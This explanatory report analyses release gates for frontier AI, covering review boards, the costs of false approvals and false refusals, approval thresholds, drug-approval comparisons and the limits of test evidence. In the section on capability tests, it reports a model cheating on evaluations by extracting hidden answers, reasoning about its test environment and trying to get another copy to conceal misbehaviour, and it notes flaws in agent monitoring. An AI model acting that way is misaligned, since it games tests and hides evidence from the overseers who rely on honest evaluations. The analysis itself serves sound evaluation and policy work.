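# Pre-deployment review boards and release gating for AI systems: incentives, delays and the cost of false refusals

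## What a release gate is and the two ways it can be wrong

A release gate is a point at which an AI system needs approval from someone with authority before it can move closer to its users. The US government improvised one in June 2026, when two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An immediate general release would have given attackers, along with everyone else, a model that is good at finding flaws in software, but limiting the release, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

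A review board is the group of people who examine the evidence at a gate, whatever their organisation calls them. Some boards make the release decision, and others advise the person who makes it. Amazon's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, combines the two. The team that tests a model for dangerous capabilities reports any result over a set limit to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then reviews the tests of the safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision".

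Most of the dispute over gates concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition shifts as the field advances, which makes it awkward to legislate on, and California and the federal government have drawn the line differently. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses hacking ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, which systems count as "covered frontier models". A model above California's computing threshold but poor at hacking would fall under the Californian rule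 only.

### What can be gated, and by whom

An AI system may pass through several release gates, of which the public launch is the most visible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts the release of a standalone model, an application or a service as deployment. Each may need its own decision, because a model that is acceptable as a chatbot may not be acceptable inside a product that lets it run commands on a customer's computers. Giving a new group of users access to an existing system is another step that someone can hold up.

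Project managers put gates earlier still. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the example of a company, RobotCorp, whose head of product development must decide at a "gate review" whether to keep paying for safety work. The decision to deploy comes at a later gate. The paper classes a halt at the early stage as reversible.

Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about their public releases, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", whose staff and systems may use it before, or without, a public release. Anthropic set up a gate of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. For the first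 time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff at large use an early version, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so internal use does not count as deployment under the law. Large developers must still describe how they review the risks before they use a model extensively inside the company.

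Reviewers can approve a system, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. Conditions can include filters and limits on who may use the system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 is for everyone and has filters that pass requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is for vetted cyber defenders and doesn't have some of those filters.

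Refusals are often partial too. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview but gave it to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for security work only. This was a refusal for the public but a conditional approval for those organisations. A delay with no end date is hard to tell from a refusal until it ends. Some approvals are also easier to reverse than others. Ziosi and colleagues include recall from the market among a developer's options, which works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But nobody can recall a model once anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

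The company developing a model usually decides whether to release it, through its executives or a board of its staff. Governments can ask for a say in the decision. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary process in which developers give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence. Outside assessors test a model before release and report their findings to whoever makes the decision, as several groups did for Mythos Preview. Approval before sale is an old practice in medicine.

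### The two errors

A release decision has four possible outcomes, whoever makes it. Releasing the system would do either more good than harm or more harm than good, and the reviewers either release it or do not.

| | Benefits would outweigh harms | Harms would outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers release the system** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **Reviewers withhold the system** | False refusal | Correct refusal |

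A release gate can be wrong by approving a system whose harms outweigh its benefits (a false approval) or by refusing one whose benefits outweigh its harms (a false refusal). If releasing a system would bring benefit B and harm H, a false approval loses H − B compared with withholding the system, and a false refusal loses B − H compared with releasing it.

Because the definitions depend on the balance of benefits and harms, a harm after release does not by itself make the approval false. A coding model that helps a thief steal a million dollars but saves its other users a billion is a correct approval and belongs in the top left cell. A false approval can also look correct by luck. If a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of enabling a catastrophe, approving it will look correct ninety-nine times in a hundred.

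Which column a system belongs in also depends on the kind of release under review, so it isn't enough for a board to ask only whether the model is safe. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos Preview's ability to find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers is valuable for defence but could also speed up attacks if broadly available. The same model may therefore belong in the right-hand column as a general release and in the left-hand column as a tool for a limited set of defenders.

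Delay cost is the benefit lost because a system that reviewers eventually approve arrives later. It differs from the cost of a false refusal because the system is still approved. OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gave the date of the general launch as 9 July. Suppose that the model brings the people still waiting for it a net benefit of b per day, and that a successor will replace it on a fixed date. Those people lose 13b over the thirteen days, because launching later doesn't postpone the model's replacement. If its successors are delayed too, the loss grows. The extra time can also lead to improvements, such as a better filter or a patched browser, and a sensible reviewer weighs that gain against the 13b.

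Over-blocking is a separate problem that occurs after approval, when a released model or its filters refuse legitimate requests. A developer can accept more over-blocking to avoid a delay. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), holding the whole model back until the safeguards were much further along would have taken weeks or months.

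Over-blocking can also be observed. The user notices it, the developer can log it, and a tester can send many harmless questions and count the rejections. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models this way and found over-blocking rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered, rightly or wrongly, in under 5% of sessions, and in August Anthropic reported that a retrained filter had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. There is no comparable session data for a system that was never released.

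### Why false refusals are hard to count

When a released model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, investigators know where and when the attack happened and have logs to examine, so they have some chance of tracing it back to the model. If reviewers withhold a model that would have found the vulnerability first, the break-in still happens, but nobody connects it with their refusal. Harms from released models can also be hard to trace. Ziosi and colleagues list manipulation and the erosion of trust among the diffuse harms of frontier AI, and these have no obvious victims. But a false approval at least puts a system into use, where researchers can study it.

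Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) define it as arising when "historical decision making blinds us to the true outcome for certain instances". The usual example, discussed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. The court can see what defendants do before trial only if the judge releases them. No amount of data alone can show what a particular detained person would have done if released. That requires an added assumption, such as that detention changes behaviour in the same direction for everyone it affects.

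In a hypothetical example, a board reviews 100 systems, releases 80 and withholds 20. Four of the released systems turn out to do more harm than good, so 95% of the approvals were right. The number of withheld systems that were harmful, x, could be anything from 0 to 20, and the board's record of outcomes doesn't narrow that range. The board therefore made 76 + x correct decisions, which is between 76 and 96. It caught x of the 4 + x harmful systems, or between 0% and 83%, and wrongly withheld 20 − x of the 96 − x beneficial ones, or between 0% and 21%. The only mistakes in its record are the four harmful releases, so a board that learns only from its observed mistakes can only learn to refuse more systems.

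Other fields have ways to fill the gap, but most of them work poorly for AI releases. Lenders use "reject inference", described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), to estimate how rejected applicants would have turned out, in some versions by extrapolating from accepted ones. But if reviewers withhold a model because it is more capable than anything on the market, there is no comparable released model to extrapolate from.

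Researchers can use a neater method in courts where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. They compare strict judges with lenient ones, and use the defendants whom only the lenient judges release to estimate what the strict judges' extra detainees would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this kind of variation. But frontier models are few, and they are not assigned to boards at random, because each company reviews its own.

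De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels. They propose relying on agreement among experts, so that when experts consistently reject a kind of case, the analyst assumes it would have gone badly. For a release gate this assumption is circular, because the question is whether reviewers are too cautious even when they all agree. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more modest approach to forecasting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For patients whose outcome is unknown, it uses experts' guesses at what would have happened and treats those guesses as imperfect. An AI developer could do the same, although the experts best placed to guess may be the ones who advised against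 release.

Part of the loss from a refusal becomes visible if the refusal turns out to be temporary. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, then put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release in June. Customers' use of Fable 5 gives only a rough idea of what they missed in those two months, because the new filters that made the June release acceptable to Anthropic were not ready in April. Partners with early access can provide some evidence sooner. Neither kind of evidence exists for a system that its developer permanently shelves before any outsider has tried it, or never builds because it expects a refusal.

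## Where to set the bar for approval

Reviewers must decide before anyone knows whether a system will do more harm than good, so they can only work with a probability. The approval threshold is the highest probability of serious harm at which approval is still the better choice. It follows from how bad it is to approve a harmful system compared with refusing a beneficial one.

Call a system harmful if releasing it would do more harm than good, and safe otherwise. Let H be the loss when reviewers release a harmful system, and B the benefit that people go without when reviewers withhold a safe one. Both are now net figures, so H is what remains after subtracting any good that the harmful system does. If a system is harmful with probability p, releasing it carries an expected loss of pH, and withholding it carries an expected loss of (1 − p)B. Releasing is the better choice when pH < (1 − p)B,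 which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H).

The bar depends only on how harmful a false approval is relative to a false refusal. If the two are equally harmful, reviewers should release any system that is more likely safe than not. If a false approval is 50 times as harmful, they should release a system only when p is below 1/51, or 1.96%. The formula uses harm to society, and a reviewer whose own losses from the two errors have a different ratio will set a different bar.

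*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* recounts a formula that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer described in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the good that treatment does a sick patient and H is the harm it does a healthy one. The same formula applies at a release gate, where withholding the system is the treatment. The harm of releasing an unsafe system then takes the place of B, and the benefit of releasing a safe one takes the place of H.

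Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that it is easy to count the same bad outcome in both the probability and the values of H and B, which have to be independent of the probability. For example, a board might put the chance of a model causing a serious attack at 2% and set H at 50 times B. Someone points out that only one dangerous model in ten ever leads to an attack, so the board cuts H to 5 times B. This raises the threshold from 1.96% to 16.7%, and the board approves the model. But the 2% was already the chance of an attack, so the board has counted the one-in-ten twice.

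### A thousand systems

Suppose a board reviews 1,000 systems, 20 of which are harmful, and let B = 1 and H = 50. Without further information, every system has a 2% chance of being harmful, which is just over the threshold of 1.96%. Approving everything would result in a loss of 20 × 50 = 1,000, and refusing everything would result in a loss of 980 × 1 = 980, so the board should refuse them all.

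Suppose the board has a test that flags 80% of the harmful systems (its sensitivity) and 10% of the safe ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Harmful systems | Safe systems | Chance that a system in this row is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test flags it** | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| **Test passes it** | 4 | 882 | 0.45% |

A pass puts a system's probability of harm well below the threshold and a flag puts it well above, so the board should release the systems that pass and withhold those that are flagged. It then releases four harmful systems and withholds 98 safe ones, for a total loss of 4 × 50 + 98 = 298. About six in seven of the systems it refuses are safe, which looks terrible in isolation, but approving the flagged systems as well would add 800 in harm to recover 98 in benefit.

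Raise H to 500 and the threshold falls to 0.2%. Now even a pass, at 0.45%, isn't good enough.

| Policy | Total loss if H = 50 | Total loss if H = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Refuse everything | 980 | 980 |
| Approve what passes the test | 298 | 2,098 |

The test is as accurate as before, but the board should now refuse every system whatever the result. With these error rates, the result can change the decision only when H is between about 6 and 220 times B. The board should release even flagged systems if H is below that range, and needs a better test or a ban if H is above it. If sensitivity rose to 95% with the same false alarm rate, the board would release only one harmful system, a pass would lower p to 0.11%, and the total loss from following the test would be 598 even with H at 500.

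*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer expressed similar limits as starting probabilities. A doctor should rule out the disease without testing below the lower limit and treat without testing above the upper one. For the board's original test and H = 50, these limits are 0.25% and 8.3%. A company that reviews many small updates, of which perhaps one in a thousand is harmful, would do better to release them untested than to act on this test's flags.

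### Paying for a better answer with delay

The board may want to retest the 114 flagged systems before refusing them, because 98 are safe. Suppose the second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. On average, it clears 3.2 of the 16 harmful systems and 88.2 of the 98 safe ones. Of the systems it clears, 3.5% are harmful, which is still above the 1.96% cutoff, so the board still refuses all 114 and the retest was a waste of time.

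A retest with a sensitivity of 95% and the same false alarm rate would clear only 0.8 harmful systems, lowering the harmful share of cleared systems to 0.9%. Releasing the cleared systems would gain 88.2 and lose 0.8 × 50 = 40.

But the retest takes time, and users lose part of the benefit while they wait. If the delay destroys a share d of the benefit, the gain shrinks to 88.2 × (1 − d), which covers the 40 as long as d is less than about 55%. Suppose that a model is useful for 200 days before its successor replaces it. The board can then afford to spend up to 109 days on the retest. (This assumes that a harmful system does as much damage when it arrives late. If the damage shrinks along with the benefit, the board can afford to wait longer.)

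Delay from the retest does little harm because it affects only systems that the board would otherwise refuse. The first test also delays the 882 safe systems that pass. Each 1% of benefit that they lose to waiting reduces the total benefit by 8.8, so a slow first test can easily lose more than the retest gains.

### Waiting when a release cannot be undone

The board can sometimes learn more by waiting, without running more tests, as other developers release similar models and outside researchers find new ways to misuse them. The value of waiting depends on whether the release can be reversed.

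A system can clear the threshold and still be worth holding back. Suppose the developers of the 886 systems that passed the first test want to publish the weights, which nobody can take back. Releasing them now brings a net gain of 882 − 200 = 682. If waiting six months would expose two of the four remaining harmful systems, the net gain would be 882 × (1 − d) − 100, where d is the share of the benefit lost by waiting. Waiting is better as long as that loss is less than 11%.

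If the developers instead keep the systems on their own servers, they can release now and withdraw the two bad ones once they learn which they are. Suppose a tenth of the harm from those two has happened by then. Waiting is then better only if it reduces the benefit by less than about 1%.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out this trade-off for a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, the sectors that switched want to go back, but each may find that it can't. A planner who cares only about expected output should let a sector switch when

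gain per year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of getting stuck × value lost by being stuck.

The model recommends caution only because switching can be irreversible. If no sector could get stuck with the new technology, the right-hand side would be zero and each sector should switch as soon as the technology was more productive. Each year without a disaster also lowers the planner's estimate of the risk, so the sectors with the least to lose switch first and the others follow as that estimate falls.

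In the numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors get stuck, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the planner's estimate of the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

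Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the start gives up relatively little of it. The result holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

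A release board should not treat the 40-year figure as advice. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are, and they leave out the possibility that regulation prevents misuse, which could make faster adoption optimal. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm is discovered only through use, and sooner when more people use the system. The model has two periods, and a planner who sees harm in the first can react in the second. To apply it to the board's numbers, suppose that in each period a safe system brings a benefit of 1 and a harmful one a net loss of 50, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the planner can withdraw a harmful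 system after the first period, a full release is worthwhile whenever 50p < 1.9 × (1 − p), or p < 3.7%. The threshold nearly doubles because the planner learns from the first period whether to continue in the second, so the board could release all 1,000 systems untested.

If the planner can't withdraw anything, the same model gives a threshold of 1.04% for a full release in the first period. At the board's starting point of 2%, the best first step is to release to about half of the potential users and observe the results.

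Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model writes working exploits, as they did with Mythos Preview before outsiders had access. They can't learn there what a chatbot does to a generation of schoolchildren, and that kind of harm may also be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman use language models in secondary schools as their example of something that may be impossible to roll back. A small first release makes most sense in such cases, since it provides the information without committing everyone.

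### When the worst case is a catastrophe

So far H has been a single number, but some harmful systems do more harm than others. Suppose that 19 of the 20 harmful systems would each cause 50 units of harm and the last would cause 10,000. The average H is then 548, and the threshold drops to 0.18%. Systems that pass the first test have a 0.45% chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold, so the board should refuse all 1,000. Because of one system that the test would probably have caught, the board would refuse the 882 safe systems that passed.

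The argument for letting a possible catastrophe determine the bar is that leaving it out because its size is uncertain sets its harm at zero, which is certainly wrong. Averages suit repeated risks, since a board that loses on one release can gain on the next, but there may be no next release after a bad enough catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when damages are uncertain, any chance of large ones lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

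However, the board's decision now depends on a made-up figure for the harm the worst system would do. If that figure is 1,000 instead of 10,000, the average H is 98, the threshold is 1%, and the board should release everything that passes. The decision changes at about 3,460, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 1,000 from 10,000 for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

Refusing a release can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose that one of the 980 safe systems would have prevented a disaster with a loss of 10,000, perhaps by finding a flaw in widely used software before an attacker did. The average B rises from 1 to 11.2, and the threshold returns to 2.0%, very close to its original value. A board that considers the worst outcomes of releases but only the ordinary outcomes of refusals biases the result before looking at any evidence.

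A very low threshold also requires evidence that tests can't supply. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the same approval rule and calculates how many consecutive harmless answers would satisfy it. In one example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. An acceptable model gives harmful answers at half the rate of an unsafe one.

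Testing for an unsafe rate of one in 100 prompts takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. A rate of one in 10,000 takes 92,097, and one in 100,000 takes 921,028, far more than the 100,000 independent trials that Kaur treats as the practical limit. Kaur concludes that developers need another kind of evidence for harms that rare, because more test prompts won't help.

Economic theory doesn't settle the argument either. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a risk-neutral planner, and they point to a 2023 model by Jones in which AI speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In that model, the right choice depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and whether the satisfaction they can get from consumption has a ceiling. Those are partly questions about values, and a release board has no special authority to answer them.

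A board can still ask how bad the worst case would have to be to change its decision. Arguing about whether the harm from a catastrophe could plausibly exceed 3,460 is easier than agreeing on how large it would be. The answer should count for more when the release is irreversible.

### What the method gives for drugs

Researchers have done this kind of calculation with real data for drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on clinical trials whose statistical threshold normally lets through at most 2.5% of ineffective drugs, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what figure would minimize expected harm to patients.

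An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the method in detail. A false approval exposes patients to the side effects of a useless drug. The paper uses US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment to estimate this harm at 0.07 per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). A false refusal leaves patients with their disease, so the harm is the disease's severity. This is calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability (weighted by how disabling the condition is) and dividing the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it.

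The method gives a new drug a 50% chance of working before the trial. It also charges for delay, since every extra patient in the trial postpones the arrival of a drug that works. A computer then finds the trial size and the pass mark that together make the expected cost as small as possible. These are some of the results for 25 deadly diseases:

| Disease | Severity | Best share of ineffective drugs to let through | Patients per trial arm |
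|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

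These percentages are the trial's error rates, not the approval threshold, which comes from the same formula as before. For pancreatic cancer, the threshold is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%, so the regulator should approve a drug unless it is at least 91% likely to be useless. The threshold is this high because a false refusal is about ten times as harmful as a false approval for a dying patient with no other treatment. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42%. The board in the example had a threshold of 1.96% because a false approval was 50 times as harmful as a false refusal.

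The exact figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If drugs for pancreatic cancer have a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo. The method also assumes that a false refusal does as much harm as the whole burden of the disease, as though every effective drug were a cure. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two errors would do about equal harm and the threshold would fall from 91% to 50%. The finding that the bar should vary with the severity of the disease doesn't depend on these details, so no single bar can be right for every disease.

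### The numbers that AI reviewers lack

Montazerhodjat and Lo could look up the severity of 25 diseases in a national database. Nothing similar exists for AI releases.

The most detailed attempt to estimate H is by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage when it does, and compare the results with and without AI. For a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, offered to the public through an ordinary paid interface, they estimate an extra $67.9 billion of damage a year. This figure starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs are their own assumptions, including how much vetting customers would reduce misuse. When they apply the method to biological weapons,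 they find the evidence too limited to give a number.

B is even less well estimated. Anterola and colleagues set the model's defensive benefits to zero and say that this makes their figure an upper bound. If defenders with AI prevented 75% of the added damage from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. That adjusts only the harm and leaves out everything else people would use the model for. A board that put B = 0 into the formula would get a threshold of zero and refuse everything. Anterola and colleagues avoid this mistake because they offer the figure as a guide to where companies should strengthen safeguards, not as a rule for release.

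Both costs should also include only the difference the release makes, which depends on what people could get elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that withholds an AI system's weights while attackers and defenders look for substitutes. With illustrative numbers, skilled attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find one, and defenders 1.43. After a year, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders have a substitute, so withholding the weights has delayed the defenders more.

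This isn't enough to justify a release, because unskilled attackers may have no substitute and would gain the most from the release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and each is best for some values of the inputs. A release review could try to estimate how long it would take attackers to get a substitute, but Commey has to take the social cost of a catastrophe as given.

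The remaining term is p, the proportion of systems that are harmful. The figure of 20 in 1,000 is made up, and the true proportion among frontier models is unknown, partly because there have been so few of them and partly because nobody observes what the withheld ones would have done. For chemical, biological and nuclear harms, Kaur calls the underlying rates "contested and largely unmeasured".

Rough numbers can be enough for some decisions. In the example, the best policy is to follow the first test whether a false approval is 10 or 200 times as bad as a false refusal. A board that can't agree on H within a factor of ten may still agree on what to release if it knows how often its test is wrong.

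## How good the test evidence is

A release review relies on several kinds of evidence. The developer's staff run capability tests to find out what the model can do, and safeguard tests to find out whether filters and monitoring prevent misuse. Outside evaluators repeat or check some of this work, and the developer makes the case for release in a system card or a longer risk report. An error at any of these steps can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

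### Capability tests

A capability score can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different results, depending on how it treated the cheating.

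| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference is reasonable, but it would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend, which is the kind of model a board most needs to know about.

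Testers can also miss a danger through weak elicitation, meaning they fail to draw out what the model can do. A model that declines a dangerous request gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Poor prompts or missing tools can make a capable model look incapable. To reduce the problem, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

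Some tests take longer than a launch schedule allows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) took eight weeks of laboratory work to measure how much AI helps beginners, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before it ended. Executive Order 14409 gives US agencies up to 30 days with a model, and Anthropic's review before the internal deployment of Mythos Preview took 24 hours. Testers with so little time have to rely on question sets and short automated tasks. Users then have months to find better prompts and build tools around the model, so they may get more out of it than the testers did.

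A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Training it against the faults testers find may only teach it to hide them better.

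METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. METR also said a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result is therefore ambiguous, and METR thinks interpreting one requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which conventional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

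Capability tests can exaggerate danger too. The tests for Mythos Preview included multiple-choice virology questions with images, according to a reference page on *SecureBio*, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop several of the tests. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such questions in technical language. Beginners may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong, so a high score doesn't show that the model would help them much.

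A test also can't measure the limits of a model's abilities once the model gets nearly everything right. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research by the summer of 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low", but with less confidence than before.

### Safeguard tests

A model with dangerous capabilities may still be fit for release if its safeguards work, but a safeguard that passes its tests before launch can fail afterwards. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous requests) and retrospectively revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings. A board that approved a model during those months because of its filters would have relied on incomplete protection.

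A developer's monitoring of its own AI agents can also be flawed. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in its monitoring system, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

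Safeguard tests produce false alarms when testers count every bypass as a failure, including those that reveal only what an attacker could easily find elsewhere. A skilled team with weeks to work may also get through a filter that would stop almost every real user. If the developer then widens the filter until the team gives up, the test result improves but the filter blocks more legitimate requests.

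Some safeguard tests reveal problems before a launch. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found its misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models require (reported in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### Outside evaluators and the written case

Outside evaluators can catch a developer's mistakes, but the developer usually controls what they see and may control what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its write-up. METR didn't change any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

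Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked for METR, had only Anthropic's internal report to go on when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The veto still weakens the evidence, because readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have let a harsher review be published.

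A risk report draws a conclusion from test results, and its reasoning can be flawed even when the results are right. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The model may still have been safe, but a board that read only the report would have had too little reason for confidence.

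Reviewers have to take some of the evidence on trust. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, but for many claims it still had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It also thought its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

Developers can save time by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reasoned that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison is sensible as long as the assessment of Fable 5 was right, but if that assessment missed something, the case for Opus 5 may repeat the mistake.

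Wording matters most when a result is close to a limit. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a factor just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

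METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the judgment was.

### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says these are meant to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights. The company had begun preparing them before it had a model that required them. Opus 4 hadn't technically passed the threshold for requiring them, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs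 New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, but Anthropic could not rule out that it needed them.

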